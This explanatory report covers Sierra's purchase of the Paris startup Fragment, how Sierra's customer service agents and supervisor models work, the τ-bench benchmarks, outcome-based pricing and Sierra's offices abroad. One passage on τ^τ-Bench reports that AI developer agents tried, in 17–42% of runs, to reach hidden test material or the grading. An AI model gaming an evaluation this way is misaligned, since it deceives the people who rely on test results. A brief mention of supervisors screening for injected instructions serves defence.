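# Sierra's acquisition of the French startup Fragment

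## What Sierra sells and how a customer service agent works

On 23 April 2026, Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor, who founded the American software company Sierra, announced in *Sierra acquires Fragment in France* (2026) that they had bought Fragment, a small Paris company whose software passed work between AI systems and people. *Bret Taylor's Sierra buys YC-backed AI startup Fragment* reported that the stated purpose was to strengthen Sierra's agent development in France.

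In this report, a customer service agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and carries out tasks for them, such as issuing a refund. Call centres also use "agent" for the people who answer calls, but we call them human operators.

Taylor was co-chief executive of Salesforce, which sells software to sales and service departments, and chairs the board of OpenAI, as AI Directory's *Sierra buys French AI startup Fragment* notes. Bavor says in Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful* that he joined Google straight from university and stayed for 18 years. They founded Sierra in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and launched it publicly in early 2024. Most of its clients are large businesses with many customers. Sierra's *Agents as a Service* lists the retailers Nordstrom and Wayfair, the health insurer Cigna and the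 bank Nubank, and the company says 40% of the Fortune 50, the fifty largest American companies by revenue, are clients. These businesses turn to Sierra because having people answer calls is expensive. Bordeaux (2026), in *Sierra*, puts the average cost of an incoming call at $10 to $20 and labour at 60 to 80% of a contact centre's costs.

### One return, step by step

When a customer writes to an online shop that her new shoes pinch and she wants her money back, a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, has to work out that this is a return and not an exchange. On Sierra's platform, Agent OS, several models share the work. According to Sierra's *Constellation of models*, the platform uses more than 15, some from the leading AI companies, some with openly published weights and some proprietary. Sierra divides an agent's behaviour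 into tasks and picks a model for each: a fast one for looking up orders, a very consistent one for spotting suspicious behaviour, and another that can process long policy documents without omitting or inventing details. If one supplier's model slows down or fails, the platform switches to an equivalent from another supplier. Each turn of conversation takes roughly 10 to 15 model calls, according to ZenML's *Building Production-Scale Voice and Multi-Modal Customer Experience Agents*. A couple go to the strongest models for the main reasoning and several go to classifiers. On the phone, where silence is awkward, the system also starts some model calls before it is clear whether the answers will be needed.

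The model has no direct access to the shop's database, so it looks up the order using tools, which are functions run by ordinary software. The model writes out a function's name and the necessary details, and the software runs the function and returns the result. Sierra's researchers published an example of such a toolset in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for which they built a miniature online shop. One tool finds a customer by email address, another fetches an order, and a third files a return once the agent has filled in the order number, the items and the payment method for the refund.

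The agent has to apply the shop's policy before filing anything. In the miniature shop, a customer can return or exchange a delivered order only once, and the agent must first get her explicit confirmation. The code enforces some rules of this kind. For example, a tool rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, whatever the model writes. The confirmation rule exists only as text in the model's instructions, so the tool will run without confirmation. Sierra's *Trust and reliability* describes an agent's dealings with a client's systems of record as "deterministic and controlled". This describes the software around the model and doesn't guarantee that the model will request the right action.

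A wrong answer can cost a company money. Air Canada's chatbot once offered a customer a more generous bereavement fare than the airline's policy allowed, and a Canadian tribunal ruled that the airline owed the money, as Axios' *These tech executives want to support AI agents with more AI* (2024) recounts. To guard against errors, Sierra uses additional models, which it calls supervisors, to watch the main one. Sierra's *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents* describes one supervisor that screens incoming messages for manipulation, such as text that imitates an instruction from the shop. Others audit the agent's replies and actions, and can step in, pass the case to a person or end the conversation. Sierra accepts robotic replies about fraud or illegal activity for the sake of safety, but it allows some slack in collecting an order number, because demanding the number pedantically from an angry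 customer also does harm. Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* describes monitors, which are models that review every transcript after the conversation and flag those that look incoherent, repetitive, inaccurate or wrong in tone.

The supervisors are also language models, and they can miss the main model's errors. Sierra is fairly open about this, and Bavor told Axios that there was "no silver bullet". The company says it aims to keep the error rate within bounds, not to achieve perfect obedience, and it points out that an agent that invents something once in ten thousand times will do so daily at scale.

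Some cases should go to a person. The shoes may show wear, or the customer may want to talk to a human. Passing a case from an AI system to a person, or back, is called a handoff. On Sierra's platform, the agent routes the conversation to the right member of the client's staff and writes a summary for them. LangChain's *Max Agency Podcast* reports that Sierra prefers one agent with the whole context to a chain of specialised agents, because the second agent in a chain never receives the information the first gathered. A staff member with an incomplete summary has the same problem, and the customer has to repeat themselves.

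### Ghostwriter

To set up an agent for a client, somebody has to gather the policies, connect the tools, write the instructions and invent test conversations. On 25 March 2026, four weeks before the Fragment deal, Taylor (2026) announced Ghostwriter, an agent that builds other agents. A client can upload written procedures, call transcripts, photographs of a whiteboard or audio recordings, or explain in plain English what it wants, and Ghostwriter builds an agent for voice, chat and email in more than 30 languages.

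Ghostwriter also revises agents that are already in use. Another tool, Explorer, searches past conversations for trends and weak spots. Ghostwriter then drafts a change, tests it in a sandbox (a sealed-off working copy) and prepares it for review. To make this possible, Sierra had to rebuild its platform so that software could operate it directly, without the menus and forms that people need. According to ZenML's summary, Sierra's engineers also had to tune Ghostwriter carefully to write the company's own specialised language for describing agents, which standard training data does not contain.

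People control what gets released. In Sierra's *Agent Studio*, a user makes changes in a private session, and the team reviews them before they go live. Three months after the launch, Sierra reported in *How customer teams became agent builders* that support leads and operations managers who had never written code were changing agents themselves. By early October 2026, Sierra had also added Ghostwriter to the office chat programs Slack and Teams. All of these claims come from Sierra's own description of its product.

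### Measuring reliability

A language model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* describes a simulated customer asking an airline's agent, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, to cancel a cheap ticket that can't be cancelled under the airline's policy. In one run the model checked the booking and refused, but in another it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund. Sierra's researchers designed τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for tool-agent-user) partly to reveal this inconsistency, which an average score hides.

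In each τ-bench task, one language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent being tested has to serve that customer using the tools and the policy document. Each instruction is worded so that only one outcome is correct. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer any necessary facts, such as a price. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise, regardless of how well the conversation reads. The 2024 version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

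Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure that they wrote pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right],$$

that is, the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain nothing but successes. For an agent with a 90% chance on every attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 43%.

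The best model of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail attempts and 35.2% of airline attempts, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If every retail task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been much lower, at about 2%. The tasks must therefore have differed a great deal, with some nearly always succeeding and others nearly always failing. Similarly, an agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 of 43% in the worst case, when every task has the same chance of success. If it instead always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. A business can use the second kind of agent far more easily, because it can identify the tasks that always fail and send them to human operators.

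Agents in 2024 often failed in mundane ways. Among 36 failed retail conversations that Yao and colleagues examined, 55% involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong or missing information for the customer. In another 25% the agent misunderstood or broke a rule, and in 19% it did only part of what the customer asked. When the researchers deleted the policy from the model's instructions, GPT-4o's score fell by only about 4 points in retail but by 22 in the airline domain, where the baggage and fare rules are too arbitrary to guess.

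Models have since surpassed those scores. In June 2025 Sierra released τ²-bench, which added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools and the agent must talk them through fixing a phone. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% in that domain, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists it at 91.9% in retail. Scores remain lower in the airline domain, where OpenRouter's best result on 20 November 2026 was 80.0% and the top fifty entries were within about six points of one another.

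Errors in the test may account for some of the missing fifth. OpenRouter's checker fails an agent that reports a saving of "$23,552.50" when the answer key has "23553". Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. Sierra and others have since made many repairs, but *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, still finds unsolvable tasks and a way of combining scores that overstates some models' performance. Other errors favour the agents. When the right response is to refuse, an agent passes by changing nothing, so one that sent every customer straight to a human operator would pass those tasks.

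In March 2026 Sierra introduced a harder benchmark, τ³-bench. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional bank with 698 internal documents, in which the agent must find the relevant policy and even the names of some of its tools. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of attempts, and no system succeeded four times in a row on more than 13.4% of tasks. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the right documents, the best score was just under 40%, so search was only part of the difficulty. At the start of December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, twice the best score in March.

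Phone calls are even harder for agents. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, voice agents completed 26 to 38% of tasks when the simulated callers had accents, noisy surroundings and a habit of interrupting, compared with about 85% for text agents that could reason before replying. The voice agents usually failed at identifying the customer, because an agent that mishears one letter of an email address can't find the customer's order. Barres, who co-wrote the benchmark, noted in May 2026 that voice agents had taken about eight months to close most of the gap with text models that answer without reasoning.

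All these tests start from a finished agent. *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"), released in September by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), tests whether an AI can build one, which is the job Sierra advertises for Ghostwriter. An AI acting as the developer receives business records, a simulated client it can question, an interface to the client's systems that may contain faults, and a limit on what each conversation may cost to run. It has eight hours to build a customer service agent, which the researchers then test on simulated customers the developer has never seen. The best of six set-ups, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 working in the coding tool Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the trials over 53 tasks. Its agents passed 72.8% in retail, 55.9% in the airline domain and 48.2% in telecom, but only 5.9% in banking, where the rules contain 2,969 separate facts, compared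 with 119 in retail.

How the developers failed is more informative than their score. On the largest banking tasks, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. In some tasks, only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements, yet no developer asked more than four questions before delivering. Agents scored 0.16 on average when their developers asked no questions and 0.50 when the developers asked four or more. One line of design advice raised a telecom score from 31% to 67%. In 17% to 42% of runs, depending on the tool, the developers also tried to access hidden test material or the grading, but none succeeded.

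Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* compares the 23.9% with 82.2% for the same class of model "paired with an engineer with deep context". This makes the human contribution look larger than the experiment can support, because the expert was one of the benchmark's authors and worked from the answers that the AI developers had to find. Shi and colleagues call the result an oracle reference, not the performance of an average person. Ghostwriter was not among the six set-ups, so its score is unknown. Still, the AI developers lost the most points because of rules in the records that they never read, and lost more because of questions they never asked the client. Reading files and questioning the client are a normal part of an engineer's work on site, which gives Sierra a reason to keep hiring people to build agents even as it sells software that builds them.

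### Paying by the result

Sierra's income depends more directly on reliability than most software companies' income does. Under outcome-based pricing, a client pays for each completed result, such as a resolved problem, rather than for software seats or computing used. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* also counts a prevented cancellation or an extra sale as a result. The client usually pays nothing for a conversation that is unresolved or goes to a human operator. For simple work such as greeting and routing callers, Sierra may charge by the conversation instead. Fin's *Sierra AI Pricing* says that Sierra negotiates its rates with each client and does not publish them, and puts the initial set-up fee at $50,000 to $200,000. Fin is a competing agent from Intercom, so its figures deserve some caution.

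In an example with invented numbers, a shop has 10,000 conversations a month. It pays a $2 fee for each one the agent resolves, and each one a human operator handles costs it $8.

| Invented monthly figures | Agent resolves 65% | Agent resolves 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to the agent's seller | $13,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost of human operators | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| Shop's total | $41,000 | $35,000 |

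With human operators alone, the shop would spend $80,000. When the agent improves by ten points, the seller earns $2,000 more and the shop still saves $6,000, so both want a better agent. The seller also pays for the computing used in every conversation that fails. By contrast, as Sierra often points out, when a company charges per seat, each improvement in its AI reduces the number of seats its clients need.

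But the seller is paid when a case counts as resolved, even if the customer's problem remains. CallSphere, another seller of AI agents, describes a scheme in which a case becomes billable after 72 hours of silence, with the charge reversed if the customer reopens it in that time. Suppose the agent tells the customer with the tight shoes that her refund is on its way, but it never arrives and she gives up without writing back. Her case would be billable under that scheme. If 300 of the 6,500 resolved cases are like hers, the shop pays $600 for nothing and has 300 angry customers recorded as satisfied. The fee also gives the seller a reason to keep a customer with the agent when she would be better off with a human operator.

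My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* repeats three tests from the payments company Stripe, which are that both sides should be able to measure the outcome, agree that the agent caused it, and verify the count. It adds that most disputes are about verification. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom staff explain that clients can look through the cases Fin resolved and judge for themselves. Sierra agrees the criteria for each outcome with the client beforehand, which settles the definition but not whether every case meets it. A real shop has no answer key like the one a τ-bench grader can compare with the final database.

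Income of this kind rises and falls with the number of customers who get in touch, which affects how to read annual recurring revenue (ARR), the figure young software companies most like to announce. ARR is current subscription or contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate, not revenue already earned or profit. In the invented example, $13,000 in an ordinary month gives an ARR of $156,000. If returns doubled in the month after Christmas, the same client on the same contract would give an ARR of $312,000. Sacra's *Sierra's Per-Resolved Conversation Pricing* finds that Sierra's revenue comes primarily from contracts based on usage and outcomes, so its ARR can depend more on which month is used, or whether a longer average is used, than the ARR of a company selling yearly per-user subscriptions.

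## Fragment from 2023 to early 2026: software for passing work between AI and people

Before they started Fragment in 2023, Olivier Moindrot and Guillaume Genthial led the AI team at MetaMap, a company that checks people's identities for lenders, payment apps and other businesses. Moindrot had studied applied mathematics and computer science at the École polytechnique in France, taken a master's degree at Stanford, and worked on medical images as an early employee of Owkin. Genthial's background includes recommendation systems at the advertising company Criteo and software that reads text from images, according to *Fragment*, a copy of the company's start-up profile. Moindrot became Fragment's chief executive and Genthial its chief technology officer.

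### A million identity checks a month

MetaMap was founded in 2017 and raised $70 million in its largest funding round, in December 2021. Sacra's *MetaMap, Inc* describes how the company's identity checks work. For example, a woman applying for an account with a payment app photographs her identity card, and the software reads her name, date of birth and document number and looks for signs of tampering. She takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on the card and checks for masks and similar tricks. It can then query a government registry and screen her against more than 1,200 watchlists. The payment app chooses the steps and their order.

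Some applications stall until a person reviews them. MetaMap's *Document Verification FAQ* explains that the software detects duplicate registrations by comparing full names and dates of birth, not faces, at that stage. If two women share a name and a birthday, the software treats them as one person with two accounts and flags the second application for manual review. A reviewer can often resolve the case in a minute or two by comparing the two photographs.

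Flagged cases go into a queue where the client's staff can add notes and change the outcome. MetaMap also had 300 human operators of its own. On his personal page, Moindrot writes that AI alone "wasn't enough" and that these operators handled edge cases and checked the quality of the automated work. His start-up profile gives a volume of one million checks a month, processed through internal tools he and Genthial had built. These figures come from the founders' own biographies and don't show how many of the million checks a person saw.

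### Why financial companies came first

The idea behind Fragment generalised from this experience. Altss' *Fragment* reproduces the company's stated premise that any business adopting AI would still need a human in the loop, as well as software to pass work back and forth between the AI and people. A human in the loop is a person who handles or checks the cases that nobody would trust an automated system to finish alone. Moindrot and Genthial took the idea to the Summer 2023 batch of Y Combinator, a US programme that invests in groups of very young companies.

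The founders started with operations teams at financial technology (fintech) companies. An operations team does a company's repetitive internal work, and at a fintech company much of that is onboarding (checking new customers before they can use the service) and compliance (following the rules against fraud and money laundering). The founders had spent years on one part of this work. It also suits a system that keeps people involved, because a company that lets in a money launderer has to answer to a regulator. Microblink, which sells identity software, notes in *Manual Review* that a reviewer who overrides the software must document the reason well enough to defend it to an examiner.

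Fintech companies also tend to outgrow their procedures. Lippert, Barton and Gehra (2026) argue in *Compliance Doesn’t Slow Growth*, a Boston Consulting Group paper, that companies rarely redesign their early compliance arrangements as they grow. Two people sharing a spreadsheet can handle fifty applications a day but not five thousand. Consultants who sell redesigns have a reason to find that companies need them, but several founders saw the same opportunity. Former leaders of risk product and engineering at Brex, which issues corporate cards, founded Accend, another Y Combinator company. In Y Combinator's *Accend*, they describe falling efficiency and quality as among the biggest problems for Brex's operations staff, and offer to speed up manual reviews of business applications, disputes and suspicious transactions.

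Another pair of former Brex employees founded Parcha, which was building AI agents for fintech teams. Mathews (2023) reported in *Former Brex duo raises $5 million for new, pre-revenue A.I. agent startup* that Parcha raised the money in July 2023, about two months after its public launch and before it had any revenue. Parcha started with the AI, while Moindrot and Genthial started with software for organising people and planned to build the automation on top of it.

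### What the product did

A fintech company's tasks arrive through many channels. A customer's complaint may be in Zendesk or Intercom, which handle customer messages, while a disputed payment appears in Stripe and a questionable identity card in the company's own database. Employees who have to check each system separately will sometimes miss a task. Fragment collected all of these tasks in one list, a "unified backlog", according to a software directory page titled *Fragment*, which has the fullest description of the product. Clients on the more expensive plans could also connect their own internal systems.

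The software then assigned tasks to operators automatically, so that nobody sat idle or picked out the easy cases, and helped teams meet the response times they had promised. On Sierra's platform, by contrast, an agent hands a live conversation to a person. An applicant whose documents are in doubt is usually no longer in a live session, and Microblink puts the wait at hours to days. Some applicants still give up when a review is slow.

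Because every task passed through the same list, Fragment could also calculate the cost of each task and track each team's performance. For example, if an operator costs $20 an hour and completes twelve five-minute tasks, each task costs $1.67. If she spends a fifth of the hour waiting for work, the cost rises to $2.08. According to the directory, a client that had hired an outside firm to do the reviewing could use such figures to negotiate its fees. The software also forecast how many people the client would need, which matters because new operators take time to train.

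None of these functions needs AI, so a company could have benefited from buying Fragment's software without automating anything. The part that concerned AI was a layer of human supervision that would let a client gradually automate more of its work. Neither profile explains how that layer worked. In the usual arrangement, people first do all the tasks of one type, such as reading proofs of address. The AI then proposes decisions, which people approve or correct. If they rarely correct it, the AI begins to decide the clearest cases alone, and people check a sample. This method requires a record of who decided what and how long it took, so the task list was a sensible foundation for it. It is less certain how much of the method Fragment had built by 2026. The directory's feature list covers the management of human work in detail, but the page mentions automation of decisions only as something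 for which the product lays "the foundation".

Fragment had its own website and documentation by January 2026, when Bilarna scanned them for its listing, *Fragment Turn Manual Operations into Scalable Processes*. According to the marketing in the listing, clients would cut their costs without changing their existing tools, bring in new operators faster and keep the quality of the work predictable as they grew. Bilarna names no customer and gives no client's results, and the other company profiles name no customers either. Bilarna also questioned four AI systems about Fragment. One had found "customer mentions" on the web but called the company little known outside its niche, and two could not identify it. Fragment may well have had customers who saved money, but the savings promised in its marketing are unconfirmed.

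### What automation saves, and what errors cost

MetaMap's scale, with 300 operators and a million checks a month, shows why a client might have wanted the product. The other figures here are illustrative. If a case takes five minutes and each operator works 150 hours a month, 300 operators can handle 540,000 cases, a little over half of the monthly checks. If they lose a tenth of their time to waiting and searching for tasks, they handle 54,000 fewer cases, the monthly work of 30 operators. Good task assignment alone can recover some of that lost time.

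If the company automates 100,000 of the cases, at five minutes each, it frees about 8,300 hours, or the working time of about 56 people.

The calculation assumes that the automated decisions are all correct. If 1% are wrong, the software has admitted or rejected 1,000 people by mistake. When a mistake is found weeks later, somebody has to trace the account, correct the records and write to the customer, which might take two hours. Correcting all 1,000 mistakes would then take 2,000 hours, reducing the saving to about 42 people. At an error rate of 4.2%, the saving disappears. If each mistake takes ten hours to correct, as a fraudulent account easily might, it disappears at 0.8%.

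Human supervision can recover part of the loss, and how much depends on which cases people check. In the table, operators check a tenth of the automated cases, spend five minutes on each, and catch every error among them. In the last row, they check the tenth that the software is least certain about, which is assumed to contain 60% of the errors.

| Illustrative arrangement for 100,000 automated cases | Hours of checking | Hours of repair | Hours saved overall | People freed |
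|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 8,333 | 56 |
| 1% errors, no checking | 0 | 2,000 | 6,333 | 42 |
| 1% errors, a random tenth checked | 833 | 1,800 | 5,700 | 38 |
| 1% errors, the least certain tenth checked | 833 | 800 | 6,700 | 45 |

Random checking shows the company its error rate, which it needs to know which row of the table applies. Here it takes 833 hours and avoids only 200 hours of repairs, but a smaller sample would be enough to estimate the rate. Checking 1,000 random cases takes 83 hours and should find about 10 errors if the rate is 1%, or about 42 if it is at the break-even point of 4.2%. A sensible company would check a small random sample and a larger number of the cases where the software is unsure.

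Errors that nobody discovers are worse, because the operations team spends no time fixing them, and its records would still show the full 56 people saved and a lower cost per task. The losses would appear elsewhere, as fraud, a fine, or honest applicants who went to a competitor. Software that measures the cost of each task, as Fragment's did, can therefore make careless automation look successful unless somebody also checks the decisions.

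People also make mistakes, and Microblink lists inconsistency between reviewers on identical cases among the risks of manual review. If the operators had also got 1% of those 100,000 cases wrong, and their mistakes had cost as much to repair, automation would have added no errors and the company would keep the whole saving. The saving therefore depends on the difference between the two error rates, which a company can measure only by having some cases decided twice.

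### How many people stay in the loop

Fragment's premise was that every company using AI would need people, but some of its founders' former colleagues were soon promoting full automation. Incode, a larger identity verification company, bought MetaMap in June 2024, after Moindrot and Genthial had left. SiliconANGLE's *Incode acquires MetaMap to enhance identity verification services* (2024) gives the price as undisclosed. In its message to customers, MetaMap praised its new owner's "fully automated, AI-first solution".

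Advertisements for identity software tend to make this kind of claim, but the manuals are more careful. Stripe's *Review tools*, the documentation for the payment company's own identity checks, says that its systems can decide most cases but that human judgment makes some decisions more accurate. This supports the premise fairly well if it means only that some people will remain, but the number of people mattered more to a company like Fragment. Microblink calls a review rate in the low single digits of a percent healthy for consumer onboarding. At 3%, a million checks a month would produce 30,000 cases, which would occupy about 17 people at five minutes per case. MetaMap had 300 operators, so they must have seen a far larger share of the checks, spent much longer on each, or done other work as well. One possible explanation is that, according to Sacra, human checkers still assemble court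 records from outside Mexico by hand.

Fragment charged by the operator's seat, so it would have earned far less from a client with 17 operators than from one with 300. The directory lists a Starter plan at $500 a month for 10 seats and a Pro plan from $1,000 for 25. A client with 17 operators would pay $1,000 a month, while one with 300 would pay $12,000 at the Pro plan's rate of $40 a seat, though Fragment quoted large clients a price on request, so the real figure could differ. This is the weakness Sierra sees in per-seat pricing. Fragment could have avoided it by also charging for automated cases, but the listed prices include no such fee.

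### A very small company, and two larger ones with its name

Zero G Talent, a jobs directory, lists Fragment as having "2+" employees, which fits a company of two founders, and no open positions. It also lists $500,000 from a single investor in September 2023. The investor was probably Y Combinator, which put that standard amount into each company at the time. The directory places Fragment in San Francisco, where Y Combinator has its offices, but Customer Service Manager's *Sierra Strengthens AI Agent Roadmap with Fragment Acquisition* quotes Sierra describing the company as "Paris-based".

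Digital Today cites an estimate from PitchBook, a database of private investments, that Fragment raised about $2 million. This is compatible with Zero G Talent's figure if Fragment raised more money after leaving Y Combinator and Zero G Talent missed it. Even $2 million is less than half of what Parcha had raised before earning anything.

The third figure, $9 million, is almost certainly wrong. It comes from Extruct's *Fragment Analysis*, which has the right Y Combinator batch, product and prices for Fragment, but dates the funding to July 2024 and names the founders as Shikhar Srivastav and Igal Itskovich. A different company, which writes its name FRAGMENT, raised that money. It sells a ledger, a program that records every movement of money through a financial product. Founders' Daily Briefing's *Sam Altman backs Fragment* reported the round in July 2024, and *The seed fund designed for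 founders in AI*, a page from Gradient, one of the investors Extruct lists, also links the $9 million to the ledger. FRAGMENT's founders are Thomas Neckel and Omi Chowdhury, so the names in Extruct's entry fit neither company, and the entry may mix in a third. Extruct also estimates Fragment's revenue at $78,900. That would match six or seven clients on the Pro plan for a year, but the estimate is unreliable because the entry has the wrong founders and investors.

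The newsletter's headline about the ledger company names Sam Altman as a backer of Fragment, though Extruct's list of investors has Jack Altman instead. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, whose board Bret Taylor chairs, so a reader who took the headline to be about the Paris company might also suspect that Taylor had bought a startup from a close business associate.

Fragment Data Technologies, a third company known as Fragment, launched publicly on 28 October 2026, six months after Sierra's purchase. Metinko (2026), in *Procurement startup Fragment launches with $56M*, describes it as a San Francisco company whose AI agents sort out purchasing and payment problems for manufacturers. General Catalyst, one of its investors, describes it in *Fragment Data Technologies* in terms that would nearly fit the Paris company, including "exception-heavy" work and teams stuck with manual coordination.

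| | Fragment, bought by Sierra | FRAGMENT, the ledger company | Fragment Data Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Leaders | Olivier Moindrot, Guillaume Genthial | Thomas Neckel, Omi Chowdhury | Pranav Mulgund |
| Location | Paris | New York | San Francisco |
| Product | Task lists and handoffs for operations teams | Ledger for financial products | AI agents for purchasing |
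| Reported funding | $500,000 to about $2 million | $10.8 million to $12 million | $56 million |

The upper figure for the ledger company comes from its own page, FRAGMENT's *The database for money*, and the lower one from the newsletter.

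## Sierra's expansion abroad up to March 2026

Sierra launched in February 2024, a few months after Fragment's founders joined Y Combinator's summer batch, and it had far more money from the start. Robison (2024), in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*, reported the launch and the first investment, from the venture capital firms Sequoia and Benchmark. Greenoaks Capital led the next round (Reuters, *OpenAI chair's AI startup Sierra gets $4.5 billion valuation*, 2024) and a third, which Sierra confirmed on 4 September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *AI agent startup Sierra raises $350M in funding at $10B valuation*, 2025).

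| Round | Raised | Valuation | ARR at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $110 million | nearly $1 billion | not reported |
| October 2024 | $175 million | $4.5 billion | just over $20 million |
| September 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion | below $100 million |

Investors valued Sierra at $4.5 billion in October 2024, the price of the whole company implied by what they paid for a part of it. Digital Watch's *AI startup Sierra hits $4.5 billion valuation* gives this figure and annualised revenue of $20 million. The valuation was therefore more than 200 times yearly revenue, which makes sense only if the investors expected that revenue to multiply. Sierra said it would spend the money it raised in 2025 on its platform, growth in the United States and expansion abroad.

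Sierra's revenue grew quickly. In November 2025, the company announced that its ARR had reached $100 million, seven quarters after the launch. On 6 February 2026, Sierra's *Year two in review* reported ARR of over $150 million and the company's first "$50M quarter". That phrase must refer to a $50 million rise in ARR, because a company with an ARR between $100 million and $150 million takes in only about $25 million to $38 million a quarter. The quarter also included Black Friday and Christmas, which may have inflated the figure, since it depends on usage. The rise seems to have lasted, though, as Bordeaux estimates an ARR of $200 million by May.

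At the time of the September round, over half of Sierra's clients had yearly revenue above $1 billion, and over a fifth had more than $10 billion. A company that sells mainly to businesses of that size will eventually look for customers abroad. By February 2026, Sierra claimed that its agents touched "25% of European banking", but it did not say whether it was counting banks, customers or money.

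### From London to Paris

In September 2025 Sierra had offices in San Francisco, New York and Atlanta, and its only office abroad was in London. Sierra's *London calling* introduced Suveer Kothari, who had worked with Bavor at Google for more than fifteen years, as head of the London office two months after the office opened. His team served continental Europe as well as Britain. Taro's *Software Engineer, Agent (French speaking)* shows that Sierra was looking for an engineer in London fluent in French and English, at £170,000 to £260,000 a year, before it had an office in Paris.

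Sierra expanded to Singapore next, some time between September and mid-December 2025. Its *Singapore, here we come* describes the office as a regional headquarters for a growing number of clients in Southeast Asia. Sierra's origins are also linked to the city. Taylor and Bavor had been asking businesses about problems in areas from staff onboarding to marketing, and a conversation with Anthony Tan, who runs the Singapore ride and delivery company Grab, led them towards customer support.

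On 4 December 2025, Sierra announced an office in Tokyo and an investment from Vision Fund 2, which belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank. The office opened in 2026, according to Sierra's *Announcing our partnership with SoftBank Corp*. Sierra's *Aspiring to omotenashi* called Japan one of the largest markets for business software and SoftBank the best partner for getting started there. Neither Sierra nor Axios' *Sierra secures Softbank investment and Japan expansion* (2025) gave the size of the investment. Sierra's three earlier rounds add up to $635 million, and in April 2026 Digital Today put its total funding at "more than $630 million", so SoftBank's investment was either small or left out of the count.

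Sierra announced its expansion to Paris on 15 December 2025, eleven days after its Tokyo announcement. In *Call my agent*, a short post in English and French, it said it wanted to work with France's aerospace, energy and luxury companies, and invited engineers and others to apply. Sierra's pricing suits some of these industries better than others. It charges for each resolved conversation, so it earns most from clients that handle many customer enquiries, such as an electricity supplier with millions of households. A luxury house has fewer customers, though it may pay well to have them treated carefully. An aircraft maker sells to airlines and has few customer conversations to hand over.

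In that post, Sierra did not name anyone to lead the Paris office. In the first half of 2026, it advertised for an *Enterprise Sales Leader* there, in a listing that ran until 9 June. According to another copy of the listing, this person would hire and coach salespeople in both France and Spain.

Sierra announced an office in Madrid on 12 March 2026 and one in Sydney on 23 March. Its job advertisements from that spring, such as *Sales Engineer (France)*, also list Munich, so the company had gone from one foreign office in September to seven. On 1 April it appointed Eric Eyken-Sluyters, from the part of Salesforce that sells AI agents, to run worldwide sales, with a focus on Europe and Asia according to Bordeaux.

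Sierra said in *All about the agent*, its Madrid announcement, that it was already working with several of Spain's biggest businesses. It had made a similar claim about Southeast Asia but made none about France. Sierra most likely went to Paris more to win clients than to look after existing ones, although companies often keep clients' names private.

### Why engineers need to be near the client

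Sierra's agents can speak French without the company having staff in Paris. They already handled more than 34 languages in November 2025, and the agent Sierra built for the British retailer Next covers 48 languages in 83 countries. *Software Engineer, Agent (Dutch speaking)* (2026), a Sierra advertisement for a London post, shows that the company was still basing language specialists outside Paris in June 2026.

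Speech is harder to handle than text because software first has to turn the sound into written words. Standard services do this well for American English in a quiet room, but Sierra's *Voice AI is only as good as what it hears* explains that real callers speak in short fragments, with background noise and varied accents, and sometimes switch languages. Shi and colleagues report that no single transcription supplier is best in every language on μ-Bench, a test that Sierra released in April 2026. Sierra compares more than 13 suppliers on 79 regional variants of 42 languages.

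Choosing between suppliers takes some knowledge of the language. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It counts a dropped "uh" and a wrong digit in a phone number equally, as Shi and colleagues point out, though only the wrong digit stops the agent from finding the customer. In French, people read phone numbers aloud in pairs of digits, and "quatre-vingt-douze" can mean 92, or 80 followed by 12, depending on a slight pause. A French speaker would know to test for this. Sierra may therefore need French speakers for such work, but this is an inference. The public part of μ-Bench covers only English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin, and a French speaker could do the testing in London.

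According to Bordeaux, Sierra's agents also connect to a client's customer records, billing and ERP, the software that keeps a company's accounts and stock. Sacra's *Sierra vs Decagon* says that Sierra's staff do the programming and build these connections. Every company arranges its records differently. Before an agent can refund a pair of shoes, for example, somebody may have to find out which of three dates in the order system is the day the parcel arrived. This explains why Sierra needs so many engineers. They can write most of the code anywhere, so the argument for Paris depends on how often they need to ask the client's staff such questions.

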